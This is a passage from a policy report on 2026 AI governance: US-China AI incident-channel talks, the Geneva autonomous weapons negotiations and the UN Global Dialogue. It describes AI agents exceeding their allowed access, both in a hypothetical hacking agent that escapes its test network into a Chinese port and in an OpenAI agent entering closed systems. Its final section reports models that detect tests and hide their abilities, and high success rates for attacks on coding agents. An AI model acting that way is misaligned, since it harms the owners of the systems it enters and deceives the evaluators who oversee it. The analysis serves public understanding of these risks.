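The AI item is seventh of eight in the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. A separate paragraph says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It isn't clear whether the AI channel or the military one would handle a military AI incident, such as an American naval drone that steers itself into a Chinese patrol boat. Having two channels is fine if the people running them coordinate, but otherwise Beijing could receive an apology through one and a denial through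 the other.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly set a limit for the American side, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xi had told Trump that they could "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" together, which is a broader aim than passing on warnings.

### What happened in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent told a New York audience on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. China's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither testing nor human control, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,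 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on China's access to AI chips. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

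The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his differing descriptions of it. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

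The first of these promises would cover a system that picks out a single truck as a target, while the last covers only the start of a big operation, which a president or general orders anyway. An army could keep the last promise while letting software choose a thousand targets in a day and giving an officer a few seconds to approve each one.

Beijing's published account of the meeting does not confirm any of them. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". He was speaking of AI in general, and Xinhua presents the line as his own view, not as something the two men agreed. The account does not mention military decisions, the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it is close to the nuclear statement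 of 2024. But an American official's recollection on television is weaker evidence than a sentence in both governments' texts, and easier for either government to disown.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round met as a separate session. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had called it the "next round", which suggests a proper meeting of officials. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for it. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange. If so, the dialogue is again an item in a leaders' meeting, and officials would need another date for the technical work on testing that Bessent described.

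Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce to discuss, which will leave less time for AI.

### What a working channel needs

Governments can formally establish a hotline and not discover for years that nobody is assigned to answer it. The table lists six things the two governments have to settle and what was public about them by mid-November, from Bessent and the official texts.

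| Element | What it settles | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Which office sends and answers messages at any hour | Nothing |
| Threshold | Which incidents call for a warning | Only that they must be "serious" |
| Message fields | What facts a warning contains | Nothing |
| Authentication | How the receiver knows the message is real | Nothing |
| Reply times | How soon the receiver acknowledges and answers | Only that warnings should be prompt |
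| Follow-up | What both sides do after the first exchange | Nothing |

Some details should stay secret, such as the codes that prove a message is genuine. But the incident threshold should be public, because companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident, and they need to know which incidents to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough, and this was still unclear in November.

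The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. If it is too low, reports of minor break-ins will fill the channel and the officials on duty will stop reading carefully. If it is too high, officials who have never dealt with each other will exchange their first message in the middle of a crisis. The original American proposal referred to threats to national security, which leaves unclear whose security counts. An AI agent that broke into a Chinese hospital network would not threaten American security, but Beijing would want to know about it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

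Bessent spoke of each government notifying the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This leaves a further gap, because a channel limited to such notifications would not let a victim ask whose agent it has found.

### One alert, from detection to reply

A hypothetical case shows where the missing details would matter. Suppose that on a Friday evening in December, an American company is testing how well a new AI agent can break into computers. The test is meant to run on a sealed copy of a network, but a wrong setting lets the agent reach the internet, and it breaks into the billing system of a port operator in Ningbo, China.

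An engineer in California notices the traffic at 9 pm on Friday, which is 1 pm on Saturday in Beijing. She stops the agent within twenty minutes, but she doesn't yet know whose machines it reached or whether it left anything behind. Tracing the addresses to Ningbo takes until 11.30 pm. The company's lawyers then want to know what the company would be admitting. At 1 am somebody phones the government in Washington, where it is 4 am.

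The official who takes the call has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to warn Beijing about. The port is still working and nobody has been hurt, but ports are critical infrastructure and the agent may have copied passwords. With no agreed threshold, most officials would wake a superior, who would wake another. If they send a warning at 7 am Washington time, it is 8 pm in Beijing and seven hours have passed since the engineer saw the problem.

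Meanwhile, the port's staff have found the break-in and told the police. By early evening, people in Beijing may already think an American intelligence agency is mapping Chinese ports.

A useful warning would state:

- when the agent entered and when the company stopped it
- which addresses it came from and which systems it touched
- what it could have copied, changed or left running
- how sure the sender is of each point
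- what the receiver should do first, and whom to contact with questions

The Chinese duty officer must then check that the message is real, because a forged alert could trick a port into shutting down its own servers. The officer could call back on a second line that the two governments have agreed in advance, or check a code that only they hold. The officer should send an acknowledgement within minutes. It would only confirm receipt, so the officer wouldn't need permission to send it.

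The substantive reply takes longer because technicians in Ningbo first compare the American list of addresses with their own records. Most match, which supports the claim that the incident was an accident, but one address in their records is missing from the list. At 2 am on Sunday, Beijing asks whether that address also belongs to the company and requests the agent's full log. Washington would have to get the log from the company, which may refuse because the log shows step by step how its best model finds and exploits flaws.

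A week later the Americans might send a written account and confirm that the company has deleted whatever the agent copied. The Chinese would have to take the deletion on trust, but they could check much of the rest against their own records. That is the main reason to fill in the fields carefully, since a government that used an accident as a cover story for spying would have to invent details that the victim could check.

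Most of the delay in this story comes before the two governments communicate. A rule requiring companies to report within an hour would shorten it, but a better line between Washington and Beijing would not. A company could also take longer to report than the story assumes. When an OpenAI agent entered closed parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

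### Why finance and trade officials run the talks

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the officials who negotiate tariffs took over AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the New York discussion as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) covered trade and AI as parts of one meeting.

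Discussing AI through Bessent and He made sense after the two governments failed to hold a second Geneva round, because theirs was the one channel that was meeting reliably. Using it avoided the need for a new forum, which either government might have refused. The two men had a working relationship, and both could speak for their presidents. Bessent had also come to the subject through concern about the safety of American banks.

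Running the channel through trade officials has drawbacks, though. The September summit extended the trade truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. If the truce collapses, the officials responsible for warning each other about runaway agents will be busy with tariffs, or not on speaking terms. A duty desk with its own staff could keep operating through a trade war, unlike a channel that depends on a vice-premier's schedule. Tariff negotiators also lack the expertise to interpret an agent's logs.

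The AI talks left out American chip rules, the subject Beijing cared about most in 2024. The Commerce Department writes those rules, and Bessent has voiced differences with its head, Howard Lutnick, over how strict they should be, though he played down those differences after Shenzhen. Leaving chips out probably made the September agreement possible, because the governments would otherwise still be arguing. But the rules continue to change outside the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the November curbs as a test of the improved relationship.

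The two announcements also leave out intellectual property and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Asia Times had expected the protection of intellectual property to be near the top of the Washington agenda, amid American accusations of copying. The governments might have had something to discuss on open-weight models too, since in July, according to Quartz (2026), Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of such models from China, while Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to their best ones.

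The largest omission is a limit on how fast companies build more capable systems. In the weeks before the summit, the heads of several AI companies called for stricter regulation of the most advanced development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering intended to benefit the United States.

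### The cases for and against the channel

Supporters argue that both countries are vulnerable to runaway agents. The experts who spoke to Lim and Kok after the New York talks thought that agreed rules for communicating in a crisis were among the more promising areas for cooperation, despite the rivalry. A country also gives up much less by helping a rival after an accident than by helping it build better models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expects distrust to be an obstacle.

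Each government would also learn about the other by using the channel. If China answers a test message in ten minutes, the United States learns that somebody with authority is monitoring the line. It learns not to rely on the line in an emergency if the answer takes three days and comes from a press office. Written explanations are also informative, even false ones like the Soviet account of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

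Calls on the incident line may go unanswered, as happened in Beijing in 1999, 2001 and 2023. Warm relations between Trump and Xi are weak evidence that the line would work, since it has to work when relations are bad. The best remedy is probably to use it routinely. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the two governments "need a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A monthly test message and a few reports of minor incidents would let officials answer without making a political gesture. Neither government has announced any such routine exchanges.

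A second objection is that neither text gives AI companies a role. In May, Bessent said the three leading American AI companies were cooperating with the government entirely voluntarily. Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended the summits in Beijing and Washington, but Nvidia sells chips and could say little about an AI agent that had escaped control. The US government could address this objection without China's consent by requiring companies to report incidents.

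Critics also suspect that the channel gives both governments cover for racing. It deals with accidents after they happen and doesn't slow either country down, so a president can point to it when asked about limits. This suspicion has some support. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, and in November Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Trump was open about racing, so the channel wasn't hiding it, and neither government had shown any interest in a stronger measure that the channel could have displaced. The worry would become more serious if one of them later cited the channel as a reason to refuse limits.

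### Unofficial talks and what reached governments

Scholars and former officials kept meeting during the gap in official talks after Geneva. Tsinghua University's security institute and the Brookings Institution continued the AI talks they had begun in October 2019, more than four years before the official dialogue started. In September 2024, scientists at the Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would report incidents to each other and prepare joint plans for emergencies.

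That sounds much like an incident channel, and it came two years earlier. The resemblance doesn't show that the scientists were the source of the idea. Hotlines are the first thing most people think of when two hostile powers share a danger, and Bessent's concern about banks could easily explain his interest.

Unofficial groups have access to powerful people. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, where Bessent gave his speech on 10 November, published the agreed text of an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025. In that text, both sides recognised that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone, and acknowledged that tariffs and export controls had hurt both economies, a subject the official AI talks have avoided (NCUSCR, 2025). Bessent discussed the shared risks but not the export controls. He may never have seen the text, and his government's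 position is enough to explain the choice.

In the Brookings-Tsinghua case, some wording apparently passed from officials to scholars. On 19 May 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two countries should work together so that AI "better serves the progress of human civilization". The introduction to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which Tsinghua's CISS published in June, repeats the sentence almost word for word. An institute that follows its government's language so closely can probably get a hearing in Beijing, but its American partners have to ask how much of what it tells them is independent advice.

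These groups could be most useful on the details the governments have not settled. Former officials and engineers from both countries could draft a common warning form, work through a case like the Ningbo one and see where they misunderstand each other. Nobody would have to admit to a real incident, and either government could adopt the form or ignore it.

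## Autonomous weapons talks under the consensus rule in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, longer than any other military use of AI. On 20 November 2026, the day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions, diplomats there were arguing about whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Before dawn the next morning, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

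The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. Most of the protocols cover a single type of weapon each. One banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had widely adopted them. The most recent, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, dates from 2003.

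### How the expert group works

The convention's parties give the expert group on autonomous weapons a mandate that sets its subject, meeting days and deadline. They do this at their annual meeting or at the larger review conference held every five years. They adopted the first mandate in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and informal meetings of experts followed from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Any party can attend, propose wording and object to wording proposed by others.

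The group's 2023 mandate was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The full text, reproduced in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), adds that the group should not prejudge the nature of the instrument. The word "instrument" is deliberately vague, since it can mean a treaty, a declaration or guidance for military commanders. Delegates could therefore spend three years writing what looked like treaty clauses without having to acknowledge that they were negotiating a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, described the task at the final session as "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

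In den Bosch proposed working from a rolling text, a single draft that the chair rewrites after each round of talks, and divided it into boxes by subject. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks, explained in early 2026 that delegations commented on each box and he then asked them to concentrate on their remaining differences. The method is slow, and the programme's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025.

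The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation can therefore make a concession on one box and withdraw it if it dislikes the outcome on the others. Any delegation can also reopen a sentence on the last afternoon, even if everyone agreed to it two years earlier.

The consensus rule lets any of the convention's 128 parties block a decision, even one about the agenda, the speakers or the date of the next meeting, so a state that doesn't want to discuss a subject can prevent the discussion by disputing procedure. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

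Supporters of strict rules have also used the veto. In 2011 the United States, with Russian and Chinese support, wanted a protocol that would ban only older cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. About fifty states rejected it, because many of them had already joined a complete ban and did not want a weaker agreement alongside it.

### What thirteen years produced

The rolling text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. An armed drone that circles over a battlefield and dives at anything its software identifies as a tank would qualify. On a plain reading, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would also qualify, and navies have relied on such guns for decades.

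Few governments want to ban the ship's gun, which is one reason many favour a two-tier approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. By 2023 the group had agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with the laws of war. This prohibition adds little to existing law, because the laws of war already forbid such use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the prohibited tier to include weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people.

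The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that the user of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where. ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds also told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "a moral red line", an objection that better engineering would not answer. Russia, by contrast, argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control the weapons.

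The group spent much of its time on human control. The ICRC and many governments speak of "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's rules require appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, which gives commanders more room to launch a weapon and let it search for targets on its own. The chair's drafts combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording led governments with very different armies to discuss what a commander must know and decide before launching an autonomous weapon.

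The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and In den Bosch presented it to the preparatory meeting the following week. According to his summary in the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the agreed elements include the characterisation of the weapons, a requirement of human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility when something goes wrong. The report left the nature of any instrument open.

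### The last fifteen hours

The report was weaker than the draft delegations had at the start of that week. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a later Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the final 15 hours. They deleted passages that required the weapons to work predictably and reliably. They also removed a requirement that humans review targets chosen by AI (IANS, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, 2026).

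*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, gives more of the Post's account. The UN's cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room. The Americans and Russians had each brought about ten lawyers, almost twice the diplomatic staff of other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen.

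Austria's public statement the following week supports the main point. Its delegate complained, without naming anyone, that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The agreed elements still require that it be possible to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which covers part of what "predictable" would have covered.

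The American position may have had a domestic cause. A 2023 Pentagon directive contained several safeguards similar to the ones the diplomats deleted. In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published the new version. The American delegation therefore had good reason not to commit the country to rules that the Pentagon might soon drop.

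The states that wanted a treaty could have blocked the weakened report, but they let it through, probably because they would otherwise have arrived at the November conference with no agreed text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

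### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference met from 16 to 21 November, and its main task on autonomous weapons was to write the next mandate. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines.

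Several published counts of support measured different things. Automated Decision Research found 76 states, 70 of them parties to the convention, that would negotiate on the basis of the group's text as it stood before the September deletions. It also counted 130 that had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published its own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes these 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the tally may include states that had not committed to supporting an instrument. Even so, supporters were clearly a majority and would probably have won under a voting rule.

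On the Monday, Russia objected to the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute was over the right of observers, including the European Union, to speak. Løvold (2026) had predicted this move the day before in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. To get around the Russian veto, delegates continued informally behind closed doors.

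The best published account of the Geneva talks is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold writes for a newsletter whose publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty, so his characterisations call for some caution, but he recorded the successive drafts in detail.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
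| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
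| About 2 am on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3.30 am | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

By 2 am, the supporters had already given up the promise of a treaty. Over the last two and a half hours, they also lost a verb in the text and a hint about the contents. Negotiators announced the deal at 4.30 am, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

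Under the conference's draft final document, which Jurist reports delegates approved, the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can object to the contents during the drafting and to the legal form at the end.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). One campaigner told NPR it was a "nothing burger". The mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate because the group must now produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But voluntary guidelines would fully satisfy it, which would give the United States what it had asked for, three years sooner than it had proposed.

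### Who blocked the treaty

News reports disagree about who was responsible for the collapse of the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that attributes it to Russian objections. The Swissinfo report that Ziegler quotes names the United States among the opponents of a treaty mandate. Jurist blames both Russia and the United States. When the week began, NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) listed the United States, Russia and Israel as resisting binding controls. Two EU diplomats gave Politico the longest list, which Stanciuc (2026) repeats in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. They named the United States, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey.

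These accounts mostly describe different stages of the same week. Russia held up the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" on the last night, when its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States had opposed binding rules from the start, and Løvold describes the two countries gradually weakening the text together. The other countries on Politico's list resisted a binding outcome, but none is reported to have cast the final veto.

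Under the consensus rule, a government that agrees with an objector can stay silent. Russia was always going to block a treaty mandate, so it never became clear whether Britain or Japan would have blocked one alone. In September the British delegate had asked for a way forward with "broad support" and did not use the word "treaty". The decisive sessions were closed, so there is no public record of who objected to what, and the longest list came from EU diplomats, who were hardly neutral. Russia very likely blocked the 2 am text, but it is unknown whether the United States would have accepted it.

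France and Germany took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of the keenest supporters of a treaty, including Austria and Brazil, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

### What the talks leave out

The group writes general rules and has no procedure for complaints. If a state believes that a rival's drone chose and killed civilians without human involvement, it can say so in a speech, but nobody has to investigate or reply.

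The definition also excludes a lot. A system like Maven, which helped American forces find targets in Iran, falls outside it as long as an officer approves each strike, however hastily. The deleted requirement for humans to review targets chosen by AI would have been useful here. NPR reports, citing the UN, that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan's war this year, but people still control those drones to some extent, so a treaty on fully autonomous weapons might not have affected most of them. The convention also applies only to armed conflict, so police and border guards could use the same machines without breaking any rule made under it.

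### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have had more success in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

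The American vote is the main change since December 2023, when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. That resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In December 2024 the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against.

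The autumn resolution is a rather weak challenge to the consensus rule, because it is not binding and the majority used its votes to make a request of a forum where a single state can block a decision. The resolution refers to "an instrument", so a government that wants only guidelines could vote for it without contradicting its position. The 163 votes show that very few states will openly oppose talks, but they do not establish that those who voted in favour support a treaty.

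### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a separate series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The summits cover far more than autonomous weapons, including software that advises commanders. They don't need consensus, because each government decides for itself whether to endorse the closing text.

About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number supported a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

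The A Coruña text was non-binding and consisted of principles such as human responsibility for the use of AI weapons and clear chains of command. The most important military powers still did not sign it, which suggests that they object to more than legal force. This is a bad sign for the Geneva mandate, where supporters of a treaty gave up its legal force in the hope of keeping those same powers involved. It also suggests that the consensus rule is only part of the problem, since the summits had no such rule and still did not get those powers to sign.

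### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concluded from the November result that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States have done this before. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to write one outside the convention, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states have joined. A smaller group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Although 122 states voted to adopt that treaty, no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

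Sceptics say such treaties bind the states that matter least. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine ban. None of the seven states that led the push in Geneva is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, but several of the governments that reportedly resisted it are. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. A treaty among Austria, Panama and like-minded states would not reduce the Pentagon's drone inventory.

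The usual reply is that a treaty can change what countries that haven't joined do by making a weapon disreputable. Landmines are the best evidence for this. Parties to the ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, open trade in them has almost disappeared, and the United States has hardly used any since the 1991 Gulf War. Some of this began before the treaty, though, since Congress stopped American exports in 1992. The ban on cluster munitions seems to have affected manufacturers too. The last American company producing them stopped in 2016, citing the political climate as well as weak orders.

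But these norms have weakened in wartime. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine on a vast scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which never joined it. A ban without the main powers seems to hold among countries that feel fairly safe, but to be weakest among those whose neighbor has a large army and ignores the ban.

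Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Anyone can recognise a minefield, and there is no military justification for a mine that wounds a farmer ten years after a war. With a drone, an outsider usually can't tell whether a person approved the strike or the software launched it without approval, and the maker may be able to switch between the two with an update, so an army could break the treaty and plausibly deny it.

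One piece of evidence for the norm argument comes from Geneva itself. A CCW protocol would not have bound Russia or the United States unless they joined it, so both could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead, they worked through the night to prevent the negotiations. They may only have been cautious, since a state risks little by blocking under the consensus rule. But both governments seem to have expected a treaty to cause them some trouble even from outside, for instance if allies refused to take part in an operation or a supplier in a treaty country stopped selling parts.

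A treaty could also address actors other than the great powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Treaty members could outlaw private possession of these weapons and control the sale of key components, which would be useful even if the United States and Russia did not sign.

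Supporters would first have to decide to leave the CCW, or at least start a second process alongside it. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in any other forum would be "counterproductive", and Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to it. Until 2028, the new mandate strengthens their case, because hesitant governments can say the expert group should be allowed to finish. Before the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

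## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the competing summits

Four months before the autonomous weapons conference, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva to discuss civilian AI at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly created this yearly meeting in 2025 and gave it no power to make binding decisions. Its competitors include a series of AI summits, a network of government testing institutes and a new organisation in Shanghai.

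### What resolution 79/325 allows

In September 2024, UN members promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325 of August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the Assembly appoints them, with at most two from any one country or employer. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but can't tell governments what to do about it.

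The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments speak alongside companies, researchers and campaigners. Its seven subjects include safe and secure AI, human rights, open-source models and the gap in capacity between rich and poor countries. A government can use its speech to complain about another country's AI agent, but the resolution gives it no right to a reply.

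The panel and the Dialogue do not cover military AI. The limit appears in the resolution's preamble rather than its numbered decisions, but it applies to all the work of both bodies, which is "limited to the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened it over the summer of 2025. In a June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the draft of 17 July extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do.

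This exclusion still leaves many security problems within the Dialogue's scope. Criminals who attack a bank with AI agents are a civilian problem, and so is a company that loses control of its own agents. Spying is harder to classify, because an intelligence service that breaks into a foreign ministry may not belong to the armed forces. The exclusion explains why the Dialogue leaves out drones, but not why it leaves out accidents and loss of control.

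The first session could produce only a summary, which two ambassadors write as co-chairs and no government has to approve. The second is a little more ambitious, because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution sets no voting rule for them, and governments will probably seek consensus, which would make it easy for one large state to get a sentence removed.

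The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote. The United States did not force one, although that same day it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Washington had hardened its position by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

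### Two days in July

The attendance figures vary. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists 163 national delegations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports just over 3,000 participants, with more than 60 ministers. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

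Ministers had three minutes each to speak and heads of state had five, after which their microphones switched off. The Congolese foreign minister was cut off while telling delegates that the meeting would help them form a global consensus.

The panel presented its preliminary report on the first morning. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Ressa said that the report contained only what all 40 members could accept, which made it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

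Bengio told the delegates that nobody had a technical guarantee that AI systems would follow human instructions or laws. Some advanced models can detect when they are being tested and hide their abilities, so governments that rely on tests may get false results. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran, reported that attacks on coding agents already in use had succeeded up to 84% of the time in some studies. Ressa described a model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most secure operating systems. She said the same ability helps both people who want to repair flaws and people who want to exploit them.

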